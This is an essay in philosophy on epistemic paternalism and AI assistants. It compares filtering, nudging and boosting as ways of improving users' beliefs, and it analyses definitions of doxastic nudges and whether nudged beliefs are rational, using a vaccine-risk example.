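# Nudging and boosting users' beliefs: softer alternatives to filtering by AI assistants

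## Three ways an AI assistant can try to improve a user's beliefs

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how someone inquires or forms beliefs, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. It differs from ordinary paternalism, which concerns what people do, as when a state makes drivers wear seatbelts for their own safety. A judge who keeps a fact from a jury practises epistemic paternalism, and so, arguably, does a teacher who holds back the answer to a geometry problem so that the student will work it out.

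AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude answer questions about medicine, politics and history for people who often cannot easily check the answers. A developer who wants users to have truer beliefs has roughly three options. The assistant can withhold information that would mislead the user (filtering), present information in a form that makes the true belief easier to reach (a nudge), or teach the user to judge such information without help (a boost). Filtering is the clearest case of epistemic paternalism, and philosophers have objected to it on several grounds. Nudges and boosts are considered gentler, but it is unclear whether they avoid these objections or only make them harder to see.

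### The judge and the jury

Alvin Goldman introduced epistemic paternalism to philosophy in a 1991 article on the control of communication in law and society. His central example is a judge who hides a defendant's criminal record from the jury. The record is usually relevant, since someone with three burglary convictions is, other things equal, somewhat more likely to have committed a fourth, but jurors would probably give it more weight than it deserves. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a court to exclude relevant evidence when the danger of prejudicing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. If the rule works as intended, jurors reach the truth more often despite having less evidence. According to Bernal and Axtell's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2020), Goldman thought it good for jurors that such rules protect them from their own "folly".

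Goldman's account had two parts, in the summary that Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, gives of it. A more reliable party protects a less reliable one from error, and in doing so takes away some of the other's opportunity to exercise judgment as they think best. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a book-length defence of the practice, turned this into a definition that both defenders and critics now use. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if and only if it meets three conditions:

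- It interferes with people's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit (the interference condition).
- The person who interferes does not consult them about whether to interfere in that way (the non-consultation condition).
- The purpose, or one of the purposes, is to make them epistemically better off (the improvement condition).

The judge meets all three conditions, but each covers more than the jury case suggests. Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, for example, distinguishes four kinds of interference: withholding information, deceiving people, coercing them, and disclosing things they would rather not know. A doctor who insists on telling a patient a diagnosis the patient asked not to hear is therefore interfering. So an assistant cannot avoid the charge of interference simply by saying more.

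For Croce, interference is non-consultative if the interferer acts regardless of what the person thinks about it, even if the person would not have objected. Ahlstrom-Vij explains why the interferer doesn't just ask. People overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids but not why they should do so themselves. If that is right, asking first would defeat much of the purpose. The jury is also a milder case than it looks because, as Bernal and Axtell point out, people who become jurors accept that the court will keep some information from them. A person who types a question into a chat window has usually not agreed to this.

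The improvement condition requires only that an interference aim to make people better off, so a judge whose well-meant ruling misleads the jury has still acted paternalistically. Philosophers disagree about what "better off" means. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij count true beliefs gained and false beliefs avoided, a view called veritism. Duncan Pritchard and Croce would also count a gain in understanding, and Croce adds intellectual virtues such as care with evidence. An interference can do well by one of these measures and poorly by another. For example, a ruling might lead the jury to the right verdict without teaching them how to weigh a criminal record.

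Ahlstrom-Vij adds two conditions for the practice to be justified. The interferer must be able to show that the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit, compared with the alternatives. The interferer's other reasons, moral or practical, must also favour the interference or at least not count against it. This second condition looks too strong. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, reports Bullock's objection that there is always at least one reason against interfering with a competent adult, because doing so violates the person's authority over their own life. Read strictly, the condition would then rule out all such interference. A looser reading would require somebody to weigh the person's sovereignty against their true beliefs, and it's not obvious how to compare the two.

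### One question about a vaccine

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a certain vaccine is safe. It is safe in the ordinary sense that its benefits far exceed its risks, but 1 in 1,000 recipients (an invented figure) has a severe side effect, and a very small number of those cases end tragically. The developers have reason to expect that many users who read about the tragic cases will wrongly conclude that the vaccine is dangerous.

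The assistant could filter by leaving out the rare tragic side effects and telling the user, truthfully, that the vaccine is safe and that most people have nothing worse than a sore arm. She comes away with the right belief but without a fact that she would otherwise have received and might well have wanted, and nobody asked her whether to leave it out. Any answer of readable length leaves out nearly everything, so an omission counts as filtering only when its purpose, like the judge's, is to keep people from a conclusion that someone else expects them to draw badly.

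Or the assistant could nudge, by saying that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effect. The user can still work out that 1 in 1,000 does, and if she asks about the worst cases, the assistant describes them. But the wording emphasizes the good outcome, and people tend to find a risk less alarming when it is described that way. The wording is not evidence about the vaccine, yet it can shift what she believes in a direction that the developers can predict.

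The boost takes longer because the assistant shows the user how to read a risk figure and check where it came from. Suppose she has seen a headline saying that the vaccine doubles the risk of a heart condition. The assistant explains that she needs to know the original risk, because going from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 is a doubling, and so is going from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. Then it shows her how to find out who published the number and what other sources say about that publisher, and leaves her to draw her own conclusion about the vaccine.

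There is some evidence that this skill matters. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2015), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, describe a 1998 experiment in which people read about a cancer screening test. When the description said the test cut the chance of dying from the cancer by around one third over ten years, 80 percent said they would be likely to take it. When it gave the same benefit as a fall from around 3 in 1,000 to around 2 in 1,000, only 53 percent did. A reader who can convert one description into the other is less easily swayed by how a headline, a drug company or an assistant describes the benefit.

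The developers may also want more people to get vaccinated for the sake of public health. Under Bullock's classification, the interference is then "mixed", but it is still epistemic paternalism as long as one of its aims is to improve the user's beliefs. The jury case is usually mixed too, because the court wants both well-informed jurors and justice.

### Five objections

The objections to epistemic paternalism overlap in the literature, and different writers carve them up differently. Five are worth keeping apart:

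1. *Interference with inquiry.* People are entitled to look for evidence and weigh it in their own way, and the paternalist takes some of that freedom from them. Thomas Scanlon's appeal to the value of autonomy, to which Goldman was replying, is an early version.
2. *Lack of consultation.* Nobody asked the person whether they wanted this. Often they can't even complain afterwards, because they don't know that anything happened.
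3. *Bypassing reason.* The paternalist changes the belief by some route other than giving the person reasons for it. The person may end up believing something true on no good basis.
4. *Fallible or self-interested judgment.* The one who interferes may be wrong about the facts or about the person, or may have ends of their own to serve.
5. *Loss of skill.* A person whose evidence always arrives already tidied gets no practice in handling evidence, and is no better prepared for the next question.

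An intervention can be open to one of these objections but fairly safe from another. Fratantonio's *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* illustrates this with two invented cases. Peter is so afraid of spiders that he always believes there are none nearby, whether or not there are webs. His friend Jane quietly removes the webs and then the spiders. Peter's belief is now true and fits his evidence, but he doesn't hold it because of that evidence. Jenny does base her beliefs on evidence, but she trusts every book equally, including novels. Her parents leave her with only history books. She reads in one that the Second World War ended in 1945, believes it on that basis, and plausibly knows it.

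The complaint about bypassing reason is fair for Peter's belief but hardly applies to Jenny's. The complaint about losing skill, or at least failing to gain any, still applies to Jenny, who will believe in unicorns if someone hands her a fantasy novel. Fratantonio concludes that withholding evidence can correct particular mistakes, and can even give people knowledge, without making them better at inquiry overall. Fratantonio argues from cases, and grants that how much skill people actually lose when others manage their evidence is partly an empirical matter. The user with the filtered vaccine answer seems closer to Jenny than to Peter, because she may reason impeccably from what the assistant gave her.

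Goldman took the worry about fallible judgment seriously and held that interference is justified only if there are grounds for thinking the interferer an expert. Croce replies that expertise is not enough. In Croce's example, an eminent mathematician advises a young colleague to work through a famous solved problem as if it were still open, so that he will understand it fully. A week later she has forgotten this advice, sees him working on the problem and, meaning to help, tells him the solution. She knows the mathematics about as well as anyone alive and her answer is right, but she has no sense of what he needed at that moment. An AI assistant can be in much the same position. It can have an excellent command of the medical literature on a vaccine but know very little about the person asking, such as what she already knows, what she is worried about, or whether she wanted an answer or a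 way of finding one.

### Where nudges and boosts came from

Nudges come from behavioural economics. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue that some paternalism is unavoidable and does not restrict liberty. Their example is a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to choose some order, whether for the customers' good, at random, or to make them as obese as possible, and only the first option has much appeal. Putting the fruit before the desserts also doesn't force anyone to eat fruit. In a study they cite, initial enrolment in a company retirement plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the employer enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, instead of waiting for them to fill in a form. The case for nudging as a gentler tool was that it leaves every option open, and that some design decision would steer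 people anyway. Philosophers later extended the idea from choices to beliefs, where a nudge is roughly a change in presentation that predictably shifts what people think. An assistant is in a similar position to the cafeteria director, since it has to mention one fact about the vaccine before another.

Boosts came out of a disagreement among psychologists about how badly people reason. Nudging draws on the "heuristics and biases" research of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which catalogued systematic errors in human judgment, and a typical nudge puts one of those errors to good use. A rival school around Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of the errors come from confusingly presented information and that people can learn to do better. Advanced medical students, for instance, solved diagnostic problems far more often when the statistics were given as counts of patients rather than as probabilities.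 Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig concluded that policy should build people's competence instead of exploiting their weaknesses. (Hertwig belongs to the rival school, as the paper discloses.) A boost, roughly, is an intervention that builds a competence and lets people decide how to use it. Boosts are considered gentle because they depend on people's cooperation. According to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), a boost has to be open about its objective, and people who don't share the objective can decline to take part. Those who do take part can use the new skill for their own purposes, including ones the teacher never had in mind. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff did not claim that boosts work better than nudges. When they compared an existing nudge for retirement savings with a boost they had only sketched, they left the question of which would make people save more to future experiments.

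## What counts as a nudge on belief

Thaler and Sunstein devised the idea of a nudge for actions. Their 2008 book *Nudge* defines a nudge as any feature of the setting of a choice that changes people's behaviour predictably without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. People must also be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning brownies or charging extra for them is not.

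Some nudges work on beliefs too. Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Better Beliefs*, imagine a patient who asks about the risks of an operation. The doctor can say that ninety of every hundred patients are alive after five years, or that ten of every hundred are dead within five years. The patient may well think the operation is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second, though the numbers are the same. But giving someone evidence is the ordinary way to change their beliefs, so a definition that counts all evidence as a nudge is useless. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, but none is widely accepted. The choice matters for AI assistants because warning labels, confident wording and omissions count as nudges on some definitions and not on others.

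### Saghai's four conditions

Most attempts start from a definition of behavioural nudges by the bioethicist Yashar Saghai. According to Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, A nudges B when four things are true:

- A makes it more likely that B will do something.
- A does so mainly by triggering "shallow" cognitive processes in B, meaning processes that are fast, take little effort and stop short of full deliberation.
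- B's options stay the same or grow, compared with what they were before A stepped in.
- B could easily resist A's influence if she didn't want to do the thing.

Thaler and Sunstein admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided", so Saghai supplies one. A person can easily resist an influence if she can notice the pressure and hold back her response, and if nothing in the situation weakens those abilities. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and deference to authority all weaken them. Saghai gives the example of a television drug advert in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. The viewer keeps all her options, but the advert works by confusing her, so Saghai calls it a "prod" rather than a nudge.

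Honesty matters for the same reason. In one campaign, Montana universities accurately told students that 81 percent of the state's college students have four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Saghai counts this as a nudge. The same campaign with an inflated figure would not be one, because students expect the university to tell the truth and are not on their guard.

The account has a gap for people who have no view to begin with. Someone who is indifferent can't wish to resist, so Saghai's article excludes influences that create an attitude from scratch. Saghai (2013) relaxes this in a reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, and allows that such influences may or may not be easy to resist. The gap is bigger for beliefs than for choices of lunch, since people often ask an assistant a question precisely because they have no opinion about the answer.

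### Putting "belief" in place of "action"

A doxastic nudge is a nudge whose effect is on belief. The quickest way to define one is to take Saghai's conditions for a nudge and replace the action with a belief. *Nudging for judging that p* (Piedrahita and Vermaire, 2025) calls this the Doxastic Result View and rejects it for two reasons.

One problem is that the definition includes unremarkable beliefs. Suppose a cafeteria manager puts the vegetarian dish at eye level and you take it without much thought. You now believe that you have taken the vegetarian dish. The manager made that belief more likely through your shallow processes, but the nudge only influenced which dish you took. You formed the belief in the normal way, by seeing what was on your plate.

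The other reason is that the conditions about options and resistance don't suit beliefs. Most epistemologists think that people don't choose what to believe. If you watch your train leave without you, you can't help believing that you have missed it, and this doesn't deprive you of any freedom worth having. Good evidence is often hard to resist, and this isn't a flaw in it.

We could drop those two conditions and instead require that the shallow processes produce the belief directly. This solves the problem of the vegetarian dish, whose position did not directly produce the belief about it, but it makes simply showing someone something count as a nudge. Suppose you take your new iPhone out of your pocket while talking to a friend, and she immediately believes that you have a new iPhone. Her belief is fast, effortless and undeliberated, so you have nudged her under the revised definition,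 even though you only showed her a phone. Perception is among the fastest mental processes and also one of people's best sources of evidence, so the speed of a process is a poor guide to whether an influence is suspect.

### Keeping the facts the same

In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann tried to solve this by adding a condition about information. On his account, a doxastic nudge makes a belief more likely by triggering shallow processes, while preserving both "the represented facts" and the person's rational control over the belief. Rational control means that she can still revise the belief if she meets new evidence, which a brainwashed person cannot do. This test is better than asking whether she could easily refuse to believe, because it doesn't treat belief as a choice.

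In Grundmann's main example, a court has convicted a party leader, John, of murder on overwhelming evidence, but loyal party members won't accept the verdict. Alicia, who runs the court's public relations, knows he is guilty. She tells the story of the trial in a way that makes him seem suspicious, and chooses photographs in which he looks unpleasant and even ugly. Most of the party members, who already had the evidence, come to believe he did it because of the photographs. Whether they now know he is guilty or merely believe it is a separate question. Grundmann's other techniques include mentioning a claim before its rivals, treating it as common ground, and offering a high or low number before asking for an estimate.

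The requirement to preserve the represented facts is less clear. On a strict reading, the person must have exactly the same information before and after. This rightly excludes the phone, but Piedrahita and Vermaire object that it also excludes almost everything else. A cinema that sells a small popcorn for $4 and a large for $7 can make the large look like good value by adding a medium for $6.50. A politician's team can hire a much-loved actor instead of an unknown volunteer to read the lines in a campaign advert. Both look like nudges on belief, yet both work by giving people a new fact, either that there is a medium popcorn or that the actor is in the advert. Even Alicia's photographs add the fact that an unflattering picture of John exists.

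Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, a reply that shares its main title with Grundmann's paper, read the condition more loosely, as requiring that the nudger not limit the facts. Saghai similarly allows a nudger to add options but not remove them. On this reading, the popcorn, the actor and the photographs count as nudges. Unfortunately, the phone also counts, because showing it to your friend only adds a fact.

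### The normative view

Piedrahita and Vermaire think these definitions fail because they describe which mental processes a nudge sets off, when the important thing is whether the person's reasons account for the result. They propose what they call the normative view. A nudges B towards a doxastic state (a belief, a disbelief, a suspended judgment or a degree of confidence) if and only if:

1. A makes B more likely to be in that state by intervening in B's circumstances.
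2. A preserves B's rational control over that state.
3. The rational force of A's intervention does not explain its effect.

The view is "normative" because it refers to what people have reason to believe. It doesn't imply that nudges are good or bad.

The opening clause doesn't require A to want the best for B, so advertisers can nudge, and it doesn't require A to intend anything. Saghai and Grundmann both consider only deliberate nudges. The difference could matter a good deal for AI, because an assistant may have picked up a manner of speaking in training that no developer chose. That manner can be a nudge under Piedrahita and Vermaire's definition but not under Saghai's, however much it affects users.

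The clause about rational control excludes hypnosis, brainwashing and electrical stimulation of the brain. It is similar to Grundmann's condition and is easy to meet. A user who would change her mind if she saw a good study still has rational control, even if she will never look for one.

The clause about rational force matters most. Requiring that a nudge give no reasons at all would be too strong, because weak reasons are everywhere. Your car contains iron and your diet needs iron, so you have some reason to eat your car. If a respected actor is willing to read a politician's lines, that is a little evidence that the lines are true. But the campaign hopes for a much bigger effect than it would get by telling voters that the actor had agreed to read the script. It counts on the reassuring voice and voters' memories of the actor's kindly film characters to produce that larger effect. The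 popcorn is similar, since the price of the medium is weak evidence about whether $7 is a fair price for the large. The phone is different because seeing it fully justifies what your friend comes to believe.

This suggests that a rough test for any intervention is to compare its effect with that of plainly stating whatever information it carries. The test is rough because people can overreact to plain statements too.

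The normative view also allows for nudges that help people respond to their own evidence. Suppose you have good evidence for something, but Ada introduces an irrelevant distraction that would put you off believing it, and Zuzu removes the distraction before it can mislead you. Zuzu has given you no new reason, so this is a nudge, but you then believe the truth because of the evidence you already had. Piedrahita and Vermaire call this an enabling nudge. It is the most attractive kind of epistemic nudge, which is a doxastic nudge meant to make beliefs more accurate or better grounded.

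One advantage of the normative view is that it doesn't depend on dividing the mind into a fast system and a slow one, a division that some psychologists dispute. Other philosophers still prefer a psychological definition, such as Parmer, who in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* defines nudging by the mental shortcuts that a feature of the environment triggers. The normative view is also hard to apply. To classify the doctor's "ninety are alive", you need to know how far the wording moved the patient and how far it should have moved her. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that the two usually match, because people rightly treat a default or an emphasis as an implicit recommendation. If Levy were right about every case, hardly anything would count as a nudge under this definition. Piedrahita and Vermaire accept that risk. They point out that making organ donation the default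 has recruited more donors than official pleas have, which is odd if the default is only another way of making the plea.

### Changing the evidence or changing its presentation

Another approach classifies interventions by what they change. A person's epistemic choice set consists of the opinions she could hold on a question and the relevant evidence available to her. The epistemic choice architecture consists of the features of the presentation that are not themselves evidence, such as order, wording, emphasis and defaults. On this approach, an epistemic nudge mainly changes the architecture. In the cafeteria example, moving the brownies to a high shelf likewise changes the setting of the choice, while taxing them changes what is on offer.

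The word "mainly" is needed because the high shelf also makes the brownies slightly harder to get. At some point the difficulty becomes too great for the change to count as a nudge. If a search engine ranks a page so low that hardly anyone finds it, the page is still technically available, but most of its potential readers have effectively lost access to it. The same is true of severe vaccine side effects that an assistant mentions only to users who ask three times.

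In the vaccine example, saying that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effect changes only the architecture. Leaving out the rare tragic cases changes the choice set, because it takes away evidence. A "disputed" tag on a Facebook post also changes the choice set, because it gives readers evidence about how reliable the post is. A warning label therefore belongs in the same class as filtering, not reassuring wording, even though people often recommend labels as the gentle alternative to removing a post.

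The label is still less intrusive than the omission, because it adds evidence and leaves the post in place, so readers can inquire as they like. Both work through evidence, and a person who responds to either may be reasoning well from what she has. In this respect, a label is more like an argument than like fruit placed at eye level.

The distinction between evidence and presentation depends partly on the normative view. Treating word order as part of the choice architecture assumes that it has no bearing on what is true, but sometimes it does. If a patient can infer from a doctor's cheerful wording that the doctor thinks the operation is safe, the wording is itself evidence, and the doctor has changed the choice set. Many interventions mix evidence and presentation in this way. One can classify them by their main purpose or ask, as Piedrahita and Vermaire do, how much of the effect the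 evidence explains.

### Eight things an assistant might do

Suppose again that a user asks whether a vaccine is safe. The table applies both approaches to eight things the assistant might do. The verdicts are extrapolations, since the philosophers' examples mostly involve doctors, newspapers, shops and advertisers.

| What the assistant does | What it changes | Is it a doxastic nudge on the normative view? |
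| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts the benefits before the risks | Presentation | Yes, if the order affects the user's belief more than it should |
| Puts one fact in bold type | Presentation | Yes, and it may be an enabling nudge |
| Includes a counterargument by default | Evidence | No, unless the layout exaggerates the argument's strength |
| Suggests a follow-up question | Presentation at first, evidence if the user accepts | Usually only a nudge on what she asks next |
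| Pauses before answering | Presentation | Yes, if it makes some particular state of mind more likely |
| Uses a confident tone | Evidence if the tone tracks accuracy, otherwise presentation | Yes, to the extent that the tone outruns the accuracy |
| Adds a warning label | Evidence | No, unless alarm does more than the information |
| Omits a fact | Evidence | Yes, if the user would have overreacted to the fact |

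The order in which evidence is presented is a clear case of a nudge on belief, and Piedrahita and Vermaire list it among their examples of doxastic nudges. Bold type is nearly as clear a case, but it can either help or hinder a user in weighing evidence. If the assistant puts an allergy warning in bold, a user who would have skimmed past it reads it and believes it for a good reason. The bold type is not itself a reason to believe the warning, so this is an enabling nudge. If the assistant instead puts "sore arm" in bold and leaves the severe side effects in ordinary type, the user is worse placed to weigh her evidence.

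A counterargument is evidence, so a user who changes her mind because of a good one has not been the target of a doxastic nudge. The default nudges her to read the argument, which may or may not persuade her. As with the vegetarian dish, the nudge is on behaviour, and the belief that follows is formed in the ordinary way. An exception is when the assistant gives a fringe objection as much space as the medical consensus, which may wrongly suggest that the two have equal standing.

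Suggested follow-up questions are becoming more important. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT use has changed over time, found that ChatGPT increasingly tries to steer conversations with follow-up suggestions and that more users go along with them. A suggestion such as "Would you like to see how effective the vaccine is?" contains no evidence about the vaccine, but it affects which evidence the user sees next. After ten such suggestions, the user's evidence could be about as one-sided as if the assistant had filtered it, even though the assistant would have answered any question. Assessing each suggestion separately would miss this cumulative effect.

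The wording of a question matters too. "Why do so many doctors distrust this vaccine?" treats it as common ground that many doctors do, which is one of Grundmann's techniques for nudging belief directly. By contrast, *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that assistants ask questions that open up an inquiry instead of guiding people down predetermined paths. A question like "What would change your mind?" might make a user think harder without making any particular belief more likely. If so, it is not a doxastic nudge, because it doesn't meet the first condition of the normative view.

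The definitions also differ on a pause before the answer, but in another way. If the pause works by giving the user time to think, it isn't a nudge under Saghai's definition, because it does the opposite of triggering shallow processes. On the normative view it can be a nudge, because a delay is no reason to believe anything. It must still make some state of mind more likely, though, and a pause may lead different users to different conclusions. A pause that predictably leaves people less sure of their first guess meets this condition, since a degree of confidence is a doxastic state.

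Confidence also makes the assistant's tone hard to classify. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examines how the confidence and detail of AI answers affect which side people take and how strongly they take it, and warns that this influence may be neither deliberate nor noticed. Two assistants might both write "This vaccine is definitely safe." The first uses "definitely" only when it is nearly always right, so its tone is evidence, like a careful doctor's. The second uses the word about everything, so its tone carries no information, and any extra confidence the user gets from it comes from a nudge. The user may have no way to tell which assistant she is talking to. Saghai would probably call the second assistant's tone a prod, like the inflated drinking statistics, because the user expects honesty and is not on her guard.

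The disagreement over warning labels is partly about what the word "nudge" means. Sunstein counts warnings as nudges. Grundmann does too, but sets them aside as nudges that inform people and engage their reflection, unlike "brute" nudges, which trigger only shallow processes. On the normative view, a plain note that medical bodies reject a claim is not a nudge if readers give it the weight it deserves, but a flashing red triangle beside the same note may be one. So a developer who says that a label "only nudges" users could mean the word in either sense.

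The two approaches disagree most about the omitted fact. An omission changes the evidence, so it is not a nudge if nudges change only how evidence is presented. But the developers leave out the vaccine's rare tragic side effects because they expect users to overreact to them. The omission therefore raises the chance of a true belief by much more than the weight of the missing fact would explain. The user also keeps her rational control, since she could still revise her belief if she learned about the tragic cases. All three clauses of the normative view therefore seem to apply. They also apply to Goldman's judge, who expects jurors to overreact to the criminal record.

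Piedrahita and Vermaire don't discuss withheld evidence, and they may not welcome this result. They could avoid it by adopting a condition that Matheson and Joly Chock found in Grundmann, that a nudge must not limit the facts. The actor and the popcorn would still be nudges, since they only add facts, and the phone still wouldn't be, since the sight of it justifies the belief. The omission would no longer count as a nudge. Adding the condition seems worthwhile for anyone comparing nudging with filtering, because without it an assistant could withhold a fact from its users and truthfully call this a nudge.

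## Whether nudged beliefs can be rational

An assistant that says "999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effect" may leave the user with a true belief about the vaccine. But it has counted on her finding a number less alarming when someone puts it cheerfully. This is the complaint about bypassing reason, and it seems to fit nudges better than it fits filtering. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

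1. Epistemic nudges work through biases.
2. Beliefs that biases produce are irrational.
3. An intervention meant to improve people's beliefs cannot accept making them irrational.
4. So epistemic nudges fail at their own purpose.

In support of the first premise, Hausman (2022) observes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that paternalistic nudges are meant to correct flaws in people's deliberation by relying on the same mental mechanisms that create those flaws. The second premise rests on the rules of probability. "1 in 1,000 has a severe side effect" and "999 in 1,000 have none" describe the same risk, so someone who thinks the vaccine is dangerous after hearing the first and safe after hearing the second has made a mistake.

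The third premise would be weak if the subject were retirement savings. Automatic enrolment works partly because people can't be bothered to fill in a form. That is a poor reason for joining a pension scheme, but the pension pays the same amount either way, and a defender can say that the money justifies a little irrationality. Someone who nudges beliefs for the sake of the beliefs can't give this answer, because being well grounded is a large part of what makes a belief good. Nudged beliefs may also be less durable. Inertia keeps savers enrolled for decades, but a user whose confidence comes from cheerful wording could lose it when the next headline presents the same number gloomily.

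Strict veritists, who care only about true and false beliefs, can reject the third premise and stop there. Everyone else needs another reply.

### Wording as a recommendation

Neil Levy rejects the second premise, arguing in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that defaults and frames usually work as implicit recommendations, and that it is rational to follow a recommendation from someone who probably knows more than you do. For example, whoever enrolled the whole staff in a pension scheme presumably thought that joining was wise, and an employee who stays enrolled for that reason is responding to evidence. Gerd Gigerenzer holds a similar view.

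Levy discusses a study in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a CT scan. When the choice was entirely theirs, 54 percent ordered it. When they read that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers considered this a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs. Levy gives a similar explanation for why defaults and frames affect people more when they are tired or distracted. Someone who is temporarily worse at working things out, Levy argues, ought to rely more on other people's advice.

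Psychologists call the underlying idea information leakage, because the choice of a default or a wording reveals something about what the person who chose it knows or thinks. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. People tended to infer that policymakers recommended the default option, and this inference accounted for part of the default's effect.

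Leakage can happen with wording too. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, say that two frames are "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker chose. Logically equivalent frames can fail this standard. The stock example is minced beef, which people rate more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than "25% fat". As Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the leakage account, "75% lean" implies that minced beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who doesn't know how much fat is normal therefore learns something from the label's wording, and it would be odd to ignore it.

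People also don't seem to regard their responses as mistakes. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against the rule they broke hardly changes their minds. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on defaults, since people can be comfortable with a real error.

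Levy accepts that the mechanisms can go wrong. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, even where officials draw the order by lot. On Levy's account, voters implicitly treat the order as a recommendation when it isn't one, so they are reasoning from bad input. By the same logic, setting a default against people's interests is comparable to lying to them, since both work by giving people a bad reason.

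### How much of the effect the recommendation explains

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein claimed only that defaults work "in part" by revealing attitudes. If leakage explains half of an effect, the other half may still be bias, and the irrationality argument applies to that half. People's reports that they inferred a recommendation are also open to some doubt. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers' choice among pairs of stockings depended on where the pairs lay on the table, but the shoppers explained it by the quality of the stockings. People who say they followed a recommendation might likewise be explaining a choice they made for some other reason.

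Piedrahita and Vermaire accept that nudges often give people some reason, and they criticise Grundmann for denying it. Grundmann had said that people who judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind are not responding to evidence. But common things do tend to be easier to remember, so ease of recall is weak evidence. On Piedrahita and Vermaire's normative view, the reason must also be strong enough to account for the effect, which is why they point to organ donation, where defaults have more effect than official pleas. According to *A Fairly Mechanical Method for Policy Innovation* (2014), sign-up rates rarely exceed 20 percent of the population in European countries that ask people to opt in, while in countries that ask them to opt out it is not unusual for over 99 percent to be donors.

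These figures are weaker evidence against Levy than they appear, at least where beliefs are concerned, because a person who never gets round to opting out may not have formed any opinion about organ donation. Piedrahita and Vermaire themselves suspect that donation defaults act on behaviour directly. The figures show that defaults can have effects well beyond those of a recommendation, but not that the wording of an answer about vaccines does.

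Grundmann offers a better test, which is to cancel the recommendation and see what is left. Tell shoppers that the supermarket has shelved its products at random, and they will presumably still favour the ones at eye level, because those are easiest to reach. Grundmann also cites Solomon Asch's experiments from 1951, in which people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When Asch's confederates all gave an obviously wrong answer, the subjects went along with them 37 percent of the time. Levy treats agreement among one's peers as strong evidence, which it often is, but here the subjects could see that it was wrong. (Some of them may have said the wrong thing without believing it, in which case this is not a nudge on belief either.)

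The recommendation account is weakest for nudges that work through feelings. In Grundmann's murder case, photographs in which their leader looks unpleasant lead party members to believe that he is guilty. Levy says that a gut feeling is a kind of testimony from oneself, and that relying on it usually works. Grundmann thinks this is only a metaphor, which seems right, since a dislike that someone induced with an ugly photograph has no bearing on who committed a murder. Gadsby, in *Bad Beliefs*, a reply to Levy's book of the same name, argues more generally that the automatic processes behind bad beliefs include much more than deference to what other people say.

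Levy's reply probably works for some nudges but not others. For an AI assistant, much depends on why it uses a particular wording. Suppose it says "999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects" about vaccines with a good record and "1 in 1,000 people has a severe side effect" about vaccines with a worrying one. The user can then learn something about a vaccine from the wording, and she is right to respond to it. The more uniformly developers apply a nudge, the less she can learn from it. If they have told the assistant to describe every vaccine in the reassuring way, she can infer nothing about this vaccine from the wording, and any recommendation she hears in it is her own mistake.

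Where Levy's argument succeeds, it defends something other than nudging, because on either approach described earlier, wording that works entirely by giving evidence isn't a nudge. This is awkward for anyone who wants to defend nudges in particular, but it shouldn't bother the user, who has formed her belief for a good reason whatever philosophers call the method.

### Two conditions for an acceptable nudge

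Suppose that some of the effect really is bias. The nudge might still be acceptable if the user would have been just as biased without it. One defence of epistemic nudging along these lines sets two conditions, and holds that a nudge is justifiable if it meets both:

- *Veridicality Condition:* the person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- *Not-More-Irrationality Condition:* the person is not more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

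This defence accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational and rejects the third premise, at least in its strict form. If a nudge makes people right more often and no more irrational than before, it has improved their beliefs overall.

The second condition would be very hard to meet if people could form beliefs free of all such influences, but defenders argue that they can't. An assistant has to word the risk somehow, just as Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director has to put the food in some order. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also call framing a natural and unavoidable feature of communication, although they regard many framing effects as sensible responses to different messages. Critics of nudging often object that some wording is unavoidable, but choosing it to steer people is not. That is a fair point about the nudger's conduct,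 but it has no bearing on the second condition, which concerns only the user's belief. Her belief is equally irrational whether someone chose the wording to influence her or wrote it without thinking.

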